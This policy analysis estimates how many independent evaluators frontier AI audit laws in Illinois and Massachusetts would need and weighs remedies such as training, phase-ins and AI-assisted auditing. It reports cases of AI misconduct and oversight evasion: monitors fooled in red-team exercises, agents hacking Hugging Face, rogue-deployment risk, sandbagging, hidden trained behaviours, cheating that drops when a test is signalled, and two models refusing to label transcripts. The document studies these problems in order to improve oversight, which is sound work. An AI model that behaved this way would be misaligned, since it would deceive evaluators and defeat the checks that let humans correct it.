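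Commercial assessors are also entering the market. Schellman, a cybersecurity assessment firm, already sells accredited AI assurance, as its chief executive discloses in an article about the White House's agreement with AI companies (Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*). Firms like this could supply many of the compliance auditors that Illinois needs, but they add less to the supply of people who can judge how dangerous a model is.

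### What the work involves

The evaluation that takes the least work is a review of a developer's own risk report. When METR reviewed a pilot report from Anthropic in 2025, the company gave it internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees, according to the review. Not having to repeat the company's tests saved the reviewers a great deal of work, but they depended on what the company showed them.

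Reviewers can still find serious weaknesses. In a February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that its models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automating research and development. In its original review that May, METR (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim.

Testing a safety system takes more access. In spring 2026 a METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic attacking the software that monitors its AI agents for severe misbehaviour. The researcher played the part of a misbehaving model and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. However, METR thought the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also read the researcher's notes, as they can read a model's written reasoning. It therefore judged that the monitors would be very hard for models of the time to defeat.

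In October, METR reported on a similar exercise at OpenAI. One METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent three weeks on the company's monitoring system and found several new vulnerabilities. This exercise took about six person-weeks on site and the earlier one about three, and each covered one kind of safeguard at one company.

METR's broadest assessment so far, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It examined whether AI agents at these companies could start running without permission, which METR calls a "rogue deployment". The evaluators had access to the companies' most capable internal models. They used six benchmarks and eight open-ended tasks, one of which was to hack METR's own systems, and collected information about how each company used and monitored its agents.

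METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means and motive to start a small rogue deployment, but couldn't hide a large one from an active investigation. The assessment covered February 16 to March 16, and METR published the results on May 19, so the project took at least three months. METR expected the risk to grow in the coming months, so an annual evaluation of this kind would be out of date for most of the year.

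#### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In autumn 2026, developers began to host outside evaluators on an ongoing basis. On October 15, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started to receive access similar to an employee's. The team's six members received company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). If all six are technical staff, Anthropic alone is using about a quarter of METR's evaluators. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and talking to several other organisations.

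Three weeks after the announcement, METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. If six people had worked on it full time for those three weeks, it would have taken about four person-months. This is a rough guess, since some of the work may have started earlier. During the same weeks, METR also published reviews of the sections on misalignment and automated research in Anthropic's August risk report.

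Readers can check only part of the result. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, although METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other AI developers. That concern is reasonable, but the redactions mean that another evaluator can't retrace METR's reasoning without the same access. A second opinion would have been especially useful because much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

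OpenAI followed on November 16 by signing agreements with four outside assessors, including METR, Apollo Research and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) praised the choice of assessors but argued that the arrangement fell short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised in September. The overlap between the two companies' lists matters more for the supply of evaluators, because both include METR and a second contract with METR doesn't itself add evaluators.

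#### The cost of investigating an incident

Incidents also create work that evaluators can't schedule in advance. In August 2026, METR reported on its investigation of an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents left about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), and about 1.2 million file fragments on a message board they had set up.

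No small team could read all this. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) reports that the investigators gave much of the reading to other AI models and spent roughly $400,000 on model usage. METR itself warned that these assistants were often unreliable.

The investigators also had to ask OpenAI repeatedly to raise the limit on how fast they could process text. OpenAI had raised it from 40 million tokens a minute to 400 million by their last visit. OpenAI cooperated, but a less willing company could have slowed the investigation by keeping the limit low, even if it handed over every document. An evaluation budget therefore has to cover a lot of computing as well as salaries, and a law that grants access to records may also need to cover the computing capacity to analyse them.

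#### Checks that nobody knows how to do yet

Some checks would stay difficult however many people worked on them, partly because models adjust their behaviour to the user, as Transluce found. Older models' written reasoning sometimes showed that they had recognised who the user was, but Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that this is no longer visible in newer models. "We don't really know how to solve it as a field," he said.

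This problem is more basic than a lack of staff, because the coverage ratio is meaningful only if somebody knows how to do a proper check. With twice as many evaluators using the same methods, METR could review twice as many companies but might be no better at noticing a dangerous one.

Evaluators also have to keep revising their methods. Kinniment and colleagues found that models' research abilities were becoming harder to measure. Evaluations take more work as models improve, partly because evaluators need human results for comparison. If a model can finish a task that takes a skilled person 200 hours, timing one person on it takes five working weeks. Most audits get quicker with repetition, as the Sarbanes-Oxley audits did, but evaluations of frontier models may not.

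### Does an audit team have to mirror the developer's?

Maurice Chiodo claims that an audit team needs a counterpart for every development role. If he is right, the shortage would be much worse, because frontier developers have specialists in training data, computing infrastructure, fine-tuning, security, biological risks and many other subjects. METR's entire technical staff might struggle to match all the roles at one large developer, let alone four.

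The monitoring tests suggest that the claim is too strong. In three weeks at Anthropic, one person found serious flaws in software that a team of specialists had presumably built and maintained. An evaluator looking for faults, like an attacker, needs to find only one way through. Evaluators can also test what a model does without knowing how every engineer contributed to it.

Chiodo is closer to right when evaluators want to conclude that a model is safe. Suppose a model does badly on a test of biological knowledge. A biologist can judge whether the questions were good, but it may take someone who understands training to tell whether the model was deliberately holding back. A specialist in training data might need to check whether the company had removed the relevant material or the model had failed to use it. A team missing any one of these people can report that it found no sign of danger,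 but it can't conclude that the model is safe.

Developers' own staff can fill some of the gaps. Chiodo told Krywko that evaluators mainly need access to people, because an auditor with a million documents can get no more done than an auditor with none. An hour with the engineer who built a system may save a week of reading. But the evaluator needs to know enough to recognise a misleading or mistaken answer, so a team that interviews engineers still needs some specialists, though fewer.

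A small team can do useful work if the law requires it to look for faults. Certifying that a model poses little risk takes far more evaluators, with a wider range of skills. Lawmakers who want that certification should expect it to take much more work than a three-week visit.

### Why many skilled people can't serve as evaluators

Fewer people are available to evaluate frontier AI than have the right skills, because some take jobs at developers instead, some don't meet the independence rules and some can't get access to the models.

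#### Pay and shares

Developers and evaluators compete for the same machine-learning researchers. Developers can offer shares as well as a salary, while non-profits have no shares to offer. In one invented example, a company offers the evaluator testing it a job at four times their current salary, plus shares (Bak-Coleman). High pay at developers draws some people out of evaluation and gives those who remain a reason not to offend a potential employer.

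Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate. This is a sensible minimum, but it further shrinks the pool of evaluators by excluding many of the company's former employees, who know its systems best, unless they sell their shares.

A stricter rule would also cover shares in competitors, since an evaluator who owns part of one developer could profit from a harsh report on another. Bak-Coleman rightly identifies a gap in the AI Evaluator Forum's standard, which requires evaluating organisations to disclose ownership by a competitor but doesn't expressly forbid a competitor from controlling them. Closing this gap for organisations would have few drawbacks. Applying the same rule to every individual evaluator would exclude a large part of the skilled pool, because it would rule out former employees of all the main developers.

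#### Friends, funders and former colleagues

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff and has no authority that Anthropic couldn't take away.

Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Financial auditors face much stricter rules. Gyges notes that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have a conflict of interest, and suspects that METR would have to withdraw from assessing Anthropic under the same rules.

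Bak-Coleman makes a similar complaint about the whole field. A METR board member and former chief operating officer was also a founding adviser to Transluce. The head of Guidelight, another evaluation group, once advised OpenAI on policy and ethics and later ran the AI programme at Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors. METR lists funds pooled by Longview among its sources of funding. Bak-Coleman traces much of the sector's funding to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most useful ways to give money and has long supported work on AI risk.

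Connections like these make the number of organisations a poor guide to the number of independent opinions. If a regulator wanted a second team to repeat METR's work, a group with the same donors and former colleagues would be a weak choice. Such connections are common in a new field and don't show that anybody has softened a report. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some evaluators have also come under attack for their ties to effective altruism. A government that distrusts the movement may refuse to recognise them, however skilled they are.

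METR's funding rules address part of the criticism. It is funded mainly by donations, and says it has never accepted funding from AI companies and can't accept donations from frontier developers' employees. It also promises to disclose any conflict of interest it can't remove. Its reports are perhaps better evidence of independence than its policies. It has said publicly that one of Anthropic's risk reports didn't support its own conclusion, and has shown how to defeat the company's monitors.

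This record makes crude favouritism unlikely. It can't rule out a subtler bias, such as giving friends the benefit of the doubt when evidence is ambiguous, and METR says much of the redacted evidence was ambiguous. Developers also give METR significant free model usage. One investigation used about $400,000 worth of model usage, so losing this help would hurt. Accenture's position is weaker, because Anthropic pays it directly. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic has acknowledged that pooled or government money would be better.

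Gyges's other two points are harder to dispute. Six people can't watch everything a frontier developer does, and they had access only because Anthropic invited them. A mandate could give evaluators a legal right to enter, but it wouldn't provide more evaluators, and the shortage would get worse if several developers had to admit them at the same time.

#### Access and security

Evaluation is still voluntary in most places, so developers decide who can test their models. A university researcher with the skills to test a model thoroughly can't help fulfill a mandate until a developer grants access or a law requires it to. Companies more readily trust teams they already know, which helps explain why so many engagements involve METR. This also limits how quickly new groups can gain the experience that would qualify them.

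Developers have good reason to be careful, because evaluators hold information that thieves and competitors want, which makes them targets. METR reported in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and had later probed its systems. It believes they reached nothing sensitive. Still, a group of three or four talented researchers might test a model well but be unable to protect what they learned.

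Redactions could make good people less willing to do the job. Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of technology law at Newcastle University, told Krywko that redaction decisions would be political and commercial rather than technical. An academic who needs to publish may not want to spend months on findings a company can black out.

### A coverage estimate for Massachusetts

The pending Massachusetts bill would strain this small workforce the most, because it would require an independent risk evaluation about every four months. The estimate below covers only those evaluations. It leaves out the bill's yearly compliance audits, because security and accounting firms could do much of the audit work. Every figure in the first six rows is an assumption or follows from one.

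| Quantity | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | 4 | 10 |
| Risk evaluations per developer per year | 3 | 6 |
| Person-months per evaluation | 6 | 24 |
| Qualified and independent evaluators | 25 | 100 |
| Months a year each can spend on these evaluations | 4 | 8 |
| **Person-months needed per year** | **72** | **1,440** |
| **Person-months available per year** | **100** | **800** |

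The low estimate counts the four developers that took part in METR's pilot, and the high estimate allows for newer companies and foreign ones that sell in the state. An evaluation every four months means three a year per developer, or six if each developer has two models that need separate evaluations. Six person-months would occupy a team of six for one month, which is somewhat more than the rough guess for METR's October assessment, which covered a single question. Twenty-four person-months would keep the same team at the developer for all four months.

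The supply estimate of 25 evaluators counts only METR's technical staff, and the estimate of 100 adds three more groups of the same size. Spending four months a year on mandated evaluations would leave evaluators most of their time for research and voluntary work, while spending eight would make mandated evaluations their main job.

Dividing the hours available by the hours needed gives four results:

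| | Low demand | High demand |
|---|---|---|
| **Low supply** | 1.4 | 0.07 |
| **High supply** | 11 | 0.56 |

METR's staff could just about do the work by themselves if the law covers four developers and allows a one-month evaluation. If it covers ten developers with two models each and requires a team to be present all year, even 100 evaluators would have time for little more than half the work.

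A middle case shows why a coverage ratio above one isn't enough. Suppose six developers each need three evaluations a year, and each evaluation takes 12 person-months, for a total of 216 person-months. Fifty evaluators with six months each could supply 300, so the ratio is again about 1.4. But if each evaluation needs two months from a biological weapons specialist, and only four of the 50 evaluators are qualified, those four have time for only 12 of the 18 evaluations.

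Massachusetts would also have to share its evaluators. Developers that have signed the European code need outside evaluations, and Anthropic and OpenAI already have their own arrangements. If this other work took half the evaluators' time in the middle case, coverage would fall from 1.4 to 0.7. The loss would be smaller if the authorities agreed to accept one evaluation for several purposes. Evaluators could also run short at times, because developers often release models within weeks of one another and would all want an evaluator at once.

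Two technology trade groups, CCIA and SIIA (2026), asked Massachusetts to follow Virginia and Connecticut and first study whether a workable system of independent verification exists. Estimates that run from 0.07 to 11 give their request some support, since legislators can't tell from such a range whether a mandate could be met. But assumptions about demand account for more of the range than assumptions about supply, and the state controls demand by deciding which developers and models to cover and how deep an evaluation has to go. A study that only counted evaluators would therefore miss the larger source of uncertainty.

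## Ways to make a small supply go further

The numbers in the Massachusetts estimate are invented, but they also provide a common baseline for comparing how much each remedy would help. In the middle case, six developers need 18 evaluations a year, which take 216 person-months. If other work takes half their time, the 50 evaluators can supply 150 person-months, so coverage is about 0.7. The four biological weapons specialists have 12 person-months between them, and each evaluation needs two person-months of their time, so only six of the 18 evaluations can be complete.

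### Training and graded certificates

Training increases the number of qualified people. Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme with several levels. The first certificate would cover AI systems, audit methods and ethics, and holders could then add endorsements in specialties such as biosecurity or information security. People without a certificate could still take limited roles in an audit, such as technical analysis, and learn from the rest of the team.

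The limited roles would probably help soonest. A biologist who has never audited anything can judge whether a test of biological knowledge asks the right questions, while an experienced evaluator takes responsibility for the conclusion. In the example, four such biologists working three months each would double the specialist time, so 12 evaluations could be completed instead of six. But an evaluator who can't follow the biology may sign whatever the biologist writes. More people would also handle information about weapons, and vetting them could take longer than training them.

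General training raises coverage more slowly. Suppose 20 trainees each have three months a year for evaluations, work at half speed in their first year, and take up half a month of an experienced evaluator's time that year. They would add 30 person-months and use up 10, raising coverage only to 0.8. In their second year, at full speed and without supervision, they would raise it to nearly 1.

The programme is still a proposal, so the evidence for it comes from other fields. The American hospitals that prevented the most infections had a physician trained in infection control, which suggests that specialty endorsements would be worth more than a longer general course. A short general certificate could do harm if employers treated it as sufficient, as many French employers seem to have done with a few days of training for data protection officers.

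Attempts to build an AI auditing profession began before the laws on frontier AI. Semafor's *New group aims to professionalize AI auditing* reported the launch of an auditors' association in December 2023, when the field had only a handful of reputable firms and no established rules for their work. In 2026 Illinois still passed its law without requiring auditors to hold a specific certificate.

Research fellowships already teach some of the skills evaluators need. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a collection of models with hidden flaws, built for testing auditing tools. Six of its eleven contributors belonged to Anthropic's fellowship programme or to MATS, which trains AI safety researchers, and the other five worked at Anthropic. Such projects are excellent practice for an evaluator, but someone who has just worked closely with Anthropic's staff may not be the right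 person to evaluate Anthropic.

Better materials could also reduce the hours each check takes. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) wrote interview questions for everyone involved in an AI system, a scoring grid of good practice and a report template. They tried these on a company's document-tagging tool and a public agency's tool for allocating housing help, and then interviewed six experts. The materials helped them find problems specific to each system, but neither system resembles a frontier model. They designed the materials for people who already have expertise in auditing or governance. Beginners could easily fill in a scoring grid without using judgement.

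Some qualified people may decline the work because of the legal risk. Brundage and colleagues point out that auditors have far less money than developers, and that a company could sue over an honest report that lowered its share price. Auditors might therefore refuse to audit the riskiest systems, which most need checking. Brundage and colleagues suggest legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow good practice. This would cost little and require no training, but a badly written version could leave nobody liable when an audited system causes harm.

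### How high to set the bar

A certificate shows clients that someone has passed a test, whereas a licence is required to do the work at all. A strict licence excludes people who would do poor work, but also some who would do good work. If a new licence ruled out ten of the 50 evaluators in the example, coverage would fall from 0.7 to about 0.56.

The evidence on licensing from accounting is discouraging. Barrios found that requiring extra college credits restricted entry without improving quality. But those credits had little to do with auditing, so the finding doesn't show that every licence fails. An exam in which candidates had to find known flaws in a model would test skills much closer to the job.

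Lower qualification requirements bring people in quickly and change what work they can do. British energy assessors qualified much sooner than home inspectors, but they carried out a simpler check.

Standards of independence can also be too low. Bak-Coleman objects that the AI Evaluator Forum's standard is too lenient about ties to family and friends, and doesn't require an evaluator's donors to disclose their stakes in AI companies. Brundage and colleagues want watchdogs to report whether assessments meet that standard. If a government adopted the standard unchanged, evaluators with such ties would be officially recognized as independent. Similarly, California's register requires no exam, so it could give official recognition to evaluators who aren't competent.

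Regulators could require more expertise of the person who signs the conclusion than of the people who run tests under supervision, which is how the graded certificates would work. They could also inspect the work afterwards. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors", a non-profit modelled on the American audit regulator, the PCAOB. It could withdraw accreditation, pay more than government salaries, and have a second team repeat an audit with the same access.

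Inspection uses scarce people too. If the new body repeated two of the 18 evaluations in the example, the work would rise from 216 to 240 person-months and coverage would fall to about 0.63. It seems reasonable to accept the lower coverage, because without repeats nobody would know whether the other 16 were any good.

Under the draft Great American AI Act, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would license IVOs, according to Cybersecurity Dive. CAISI would also lead work on standards, study national security risks and monitor foreign competitors, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026). All of this takes technical experts, so CAISI might have to recruit some of the people it was supposed to license.

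### Starting with the largest developers

Lawmakers can require fewer checks by starting with fewer companies, just as British ministers started with larger homes. If the law in the example began with the three largest developers, it would require nine evaluations, or 108 person-months, and coverage would rise to about 1.4. The biologists could still complete only six evaluations, but those would be two-thirds of the required total.

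Applying a mandate only to large companies depends on size being a good guide to danger. Illinois and the federal draft both use annual revenue of $500 million as a threshold. Revenue is easy to check, but a company can build a powerful model before it sells much. Brundage and colleagues mention Safe Superintelligence, a developer that doesn't prioritise releasing products. A threshold based on a model's capability would cover such a company, but evaluators would have to spend time measuring that capability first.

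A phase-in also needs a start date for the developers it doesn't cover at first. When British ministers left the later dates open, they found new reasons to wait after the shortage of assessors had ended. Firms deciding whether to train evaluators for smaller developers would want to know when those developers will need them.

### Government evaluators in the meantime

Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer are preparing a bill that would let the government do some of the work until private IVOs are ready. Irwin reported in November 2026 that they had not released the text. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal had proposed a permanent government role a year earlier. Under their proposal, as described in Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, developers of the most powerful models would have to go through a Department of Energy testing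 programme before putting them on the market.

A government team adds to the supply of evaluators only if it recruits people who weren't already evaluating models, or gives evaluators more time for the required checks. The Department of Energy is a promising source because its laboratories employ weapons scientists, who are among the hardest specialists for private groups to find. If the government hired from METR, the same people would do the same work for a different employer. They might be more independent there, but developers could lose the evaluators who know their systems best.

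*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares who does the work in nine American auditing regimes. In aviation, public bodies help design the checks, collect the evidence and judge it. For the security of radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and public bodies judge only the auditors. Governments tended to do more where possible harm was severe and uncertain, the information was sensitive, and claims were expensive to verify.

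Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take part directly in the most safety-critical model evaluations, especially those that need access to a model's internal workings. Private auditors could check governance and security, and run tests that need only the model's answers. This division would suit the current shortage, since compliance auditors are easier to find than evaluators. But their study describes existing arrangements and doesn't measure which ones work best.

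By one rough estimate, a large jurisdiction such as the United States might need hundreds of public employees for AI oversight. METR has 25 technical staff, so a government that wanted a team of hundreds within a year would have to train most of them.

Irwin reports that most people working on IVOs in the United States expect bureaucracy and politics to make government evaluation slow. A compulsory test before release would make any delay obvious, because models would queue for approval as medical devices have in Europe. That would pressure the government to hire more evaluators, and also to make the test easier.

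An interim arrangement can also delay the development of the private firms meant to take over. If government evaluators do all the work, those firms have no clients to train their staff on. The bill could avoid this by placing private evaluators on government teams and setting a date for each part of the handover.

### One evaluation for several authorities

The evaluators in the example spend half their time on other work, much of which would cover the same developers. If half of that work also counted towards the Massachusetts duty, the state would gain 75 person-months, coverage would rise to about 1.04, and the biologists could complete nine evaluations instead of six.

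Authorities can share test results more easily than conclusions. A model gets the same score on a set of biology questions whichever government asks, but two governments may disagree about how high a score is acceptable. One team could run the tests for several authorities, and each could apply its own limits. Brundage and colleagues want auditing bodies to be recognized in several countries, with standards that can vary by country.

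The federal draft would also prevent duplication. Nextgov reports that it would override state AI laws for three years, leaving developers with one set of federal requirements. But if Congress blocked the state audits before CAISI had licensed enough IVOs, some developers could go without any required audit in the meantime. An agreement between states to accept each other's audits would avoid that gap. The Illinois clause on equivalent rules doesn't cover other states' audits, because it concerns federal law.

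Shared results also spread mistakes. If three authorities rely on one evaluation and it misses a dangerous ability, all three miss it. They could use some of the evaluator time saved by sharing to have a second team run the most important tests.

Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks as a company changes its model or the software around it. They want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding holds, and the finding to lapse when those conditions change. Otherwise an authority could accept a report on a version that the developer no longer uses.

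### AI systems as auditors' assistants

AI systems can run tests and read records, so each check takes fewer human hours. The three people who investigated the Hugging Face attack spent six days at OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that a similar investigation would have been "completely infeasible" in that time without AI help.

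In another example, Transluce's *Diagnosing a performance regression on Terminal-Bench with Docent* (2026) examines why OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex scored worse than its predecessor on a test of computer tasks. Using its transcript-reading tool, Transluce found in under an hour that the newer model was probably running out of time more often, in 49% of runs against 29% for its predecessor. On tasks where neither model ran out of time, the newer one did better. This matters for safety because an evaluator who looked only at the scores would have underestimated the newer model. However, Transluce makes the tool, and one quick success doesn't show how many hours it usually saves.

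#### How much the automated auditors find

Hall and Thompson tested how well AI models detect misbehaviour in transcripts that people had labelled. When the models wrongly flagged 5% of the innocent transcripts, the best ones caught nearly all the cheating on tasks and about 80% of the sandbagging, where a model hides what it can do. They could catch more only by raising more false alarms.

Suppose an evaluator has 10,000 transcripts and 100 contain sandbagging. At those rates, the AI auditor would flag 80 of the 100, along with 495 of the other 9,900. A person spending 15 minutes on each transcript would need about 144 hours to review the flagged ones, compared with 2,500 hours to read everything, but would never see the 20 cases the auditor missed. Hall and Thompson reasonably conclude that the method is very useful for estimating how common a behaviour is, but unsuitable where missing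 a single case could be serious.

Finding a hidden flaw by questioning a model is harder. Sheshadri and colleagues gave each of 56 models one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a country, and trained them not to confess. An AI investigator questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. At least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat, and in 58% with the best tool, which used a second AI model to write many varied prompts.

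Success depended heavily on how the models had learned their behaviour. The best tool worked in more than 80% of runs when they had learned it from documents describing it, even after the strongest training against confession. The tool helped much less when they had learned it from example conversations, and its advantage largely disappeared after the same training against confession. The investigator was also told that each model had a planted flaw, which a real evaluator wouldn't know. But the investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model by current standards, so newer investigators would probably do better.

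Anthropic's own tests have been more encouraging. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reported in July 2025 that one AI agent had found seven of ten implanted behaviours. Another agent wrote tests for particular behaviours, and 88% of the tests measured what they were supposed to. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) paired a person with an automated auditor. The pair identified all three models that Anthropic had trained to sabotage the company and flagged neither of the two harmless ones. But Anthropic hadn't trained the saboteurs to hide, and five models are too few for a reliable error rate.

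#### Models that recognise the tester

A test is less informative if the model behaves differently for the person running it. *User awareness in frontier models*, by Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues, gives the full account of the Transluce research that Krywko reported. They tested Claude models with 280 user identities, made up of well-known AI figures, unknown people with the same employers, other celebrities and ordinary Americans. Most of the tests ran through Claude Code, a programming tool that can show the model the user's email address.

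The average differences were small. With well-known AI figures, Claude was 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would act as it had said, and 1.5 points less confident that it could solve hard problems. Some individuals made much more difference. Claude was 7.3 points less likely to be suspicious of borderline requests from Amanda Askell, who leads the training of its character, and 14 points more likely to be suspicious of those from Emily Bender, a linguist. Askell's name also made 22 of 24 models from several developers less confident.

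Zhong and colleagues found no obvious harm in this, but the behavior is becoming harder to notice. GLM-4.6, an older model, mentioned the user's identity in 64% of its reasoning records, while the newest GPT and Claude models did so in under 3% of theirs.

Models may also change their behaviour when they know that someone is testing them. In a small experiment reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task on which it could cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line describing the task as part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. An evaluator who saw only the 7% figure would have thought the model far more honest than it was. The same line hardly affected the previous version, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. The work took a couple of days, and peralice called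 it very tentative.

Hiring more evaluators wouldn't solve the problem of models behaving differently when they detect a test, but automation can help. An evaluator can have an AI agent repeat each test under dozens of identities, with and without signs of a test, and look for differences, which would take far too long by hand. Access to the model's internal workings also helps. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) translated a model's internal signals into text and found cases where Claude Opus 4.6 believed it was in a test but didn't mention it.

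Detecting a model's awareness of being tested is only a first step. Anthropic reported that in 43% of the automated audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, internal signals linked this awareness to a choice the model made, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the company gave little indication of how the awareness had changed the model's behaviour, so readers can't tell how far to trust the audit.

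#### Checking the automated auditor

AI auditors make mistakes that people may not notice. During the Hugging Face investigation, one of METR's AI assistants left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The assistants also produced more than a thousand pages of analysis, too much to check thoroughly. METR mainly used GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, and couldn't rule out that it had lied.

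In July 2026, Anthropic used AI to search roughly 141,000 transcripts for cases in which its models had broken into real systems during security tests. The search missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth incident. Anthropic's staff found that set in August while gathering material for METR, an outside evaluator.

Evaluators can measure an automated auditor's error rate by testing it on models with known flaws, like those in AuditBench, and by having people read a random sample of the transcripts it didn't flag. They should also use AI auditors from more than one developer. Models may judge others from the same company more leniently, though Hall and Thompson have only begun to study this. Two of Anthropic's models refused to label any of the transcripts, so evaluators who rely on one developer's model could be left without an auditor.

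Checking the AI's work takes human time. If AI took over five of the 12 person-months in each evaluation and people spent two person-months checking its work, an evaluation would take nine, and coverage would rise from 0.7 to about 0.93. If checking took five person-months, using AI would save the evaluators no time. The biologists' two months would probably be needed either way, because someone has to judge whether the model's knowledge would help an attacker.

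### What could help before 2028

Illinois audits begin in January 2028, 13 months from now. The table applies each remedy separately to the example, where coverage starts at 0.7 and six of the 18 evaluations can be complete.

| Remedy | Term of the formula it changes | Coverage | Complete evaluations | Earliest likely help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four biologists in limited roles | Qualified people | 0.75 | 12 of 18 | Mid-2027 |
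| Twenty general trainees | Qualified people | 0.8 in the first year | 6 of 18 | Late 2027 |
| A licence that excludes ten generalists | Qualified people | 0.56 | 6 of 18 | After 2028 begins |
| The three largest developers first | Required checks | 1.4 | 6 of 9 | As soon as the duty starts |
| Government evaluators | Qualified people and usable hours | Depends on whom it recruits | Depends on whom it recruits | Probably 2028 or later |
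| Half of other work accepted | Usable hours | 1.04 | 9 of 18 | During 2027 |
| AI assistants, with human checks | Hours per check | 0.93 | 6 of 18 | Now |

The dates are judgements. AI assistants come first because evaluators already use them. Massachusetts could amend its bill before passing it so that the duty covers only the largest developers. Regulators could agree in 2027 to share results. Overriding state laws would take an act of Congress, and Irwin thought even the narrower FRONTIER Act was unlikely to pass in the current Congress.

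The timeline for accreditation is the hardest to predict. American hospitals had to have an infection control programme four years before certification for its staff began. Britain had nearly 5,800 accredited energy assessors nine months after approving their qualification. A short course could perhaps produce accredited compliance auditors as quickly, but judging a frontier model takes more than a few weeks' training.

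A licence could lower coverage and still be worthwhile if the people it excluded would have done careless work. Coverage counts hours of careless work as if they were useful, so lawmakers shouldn't choose a remedy on that figure alone.

Two modest changes would do more together than either would alone. If the duty applied at first only to the three largest developers, and four biologists joined in limited roles, the specialists would have 24 person-months for work that needs 18, enough to complete all nine evaluations. The other three developers would have to wait, and the law should give the date their evaluations begin.
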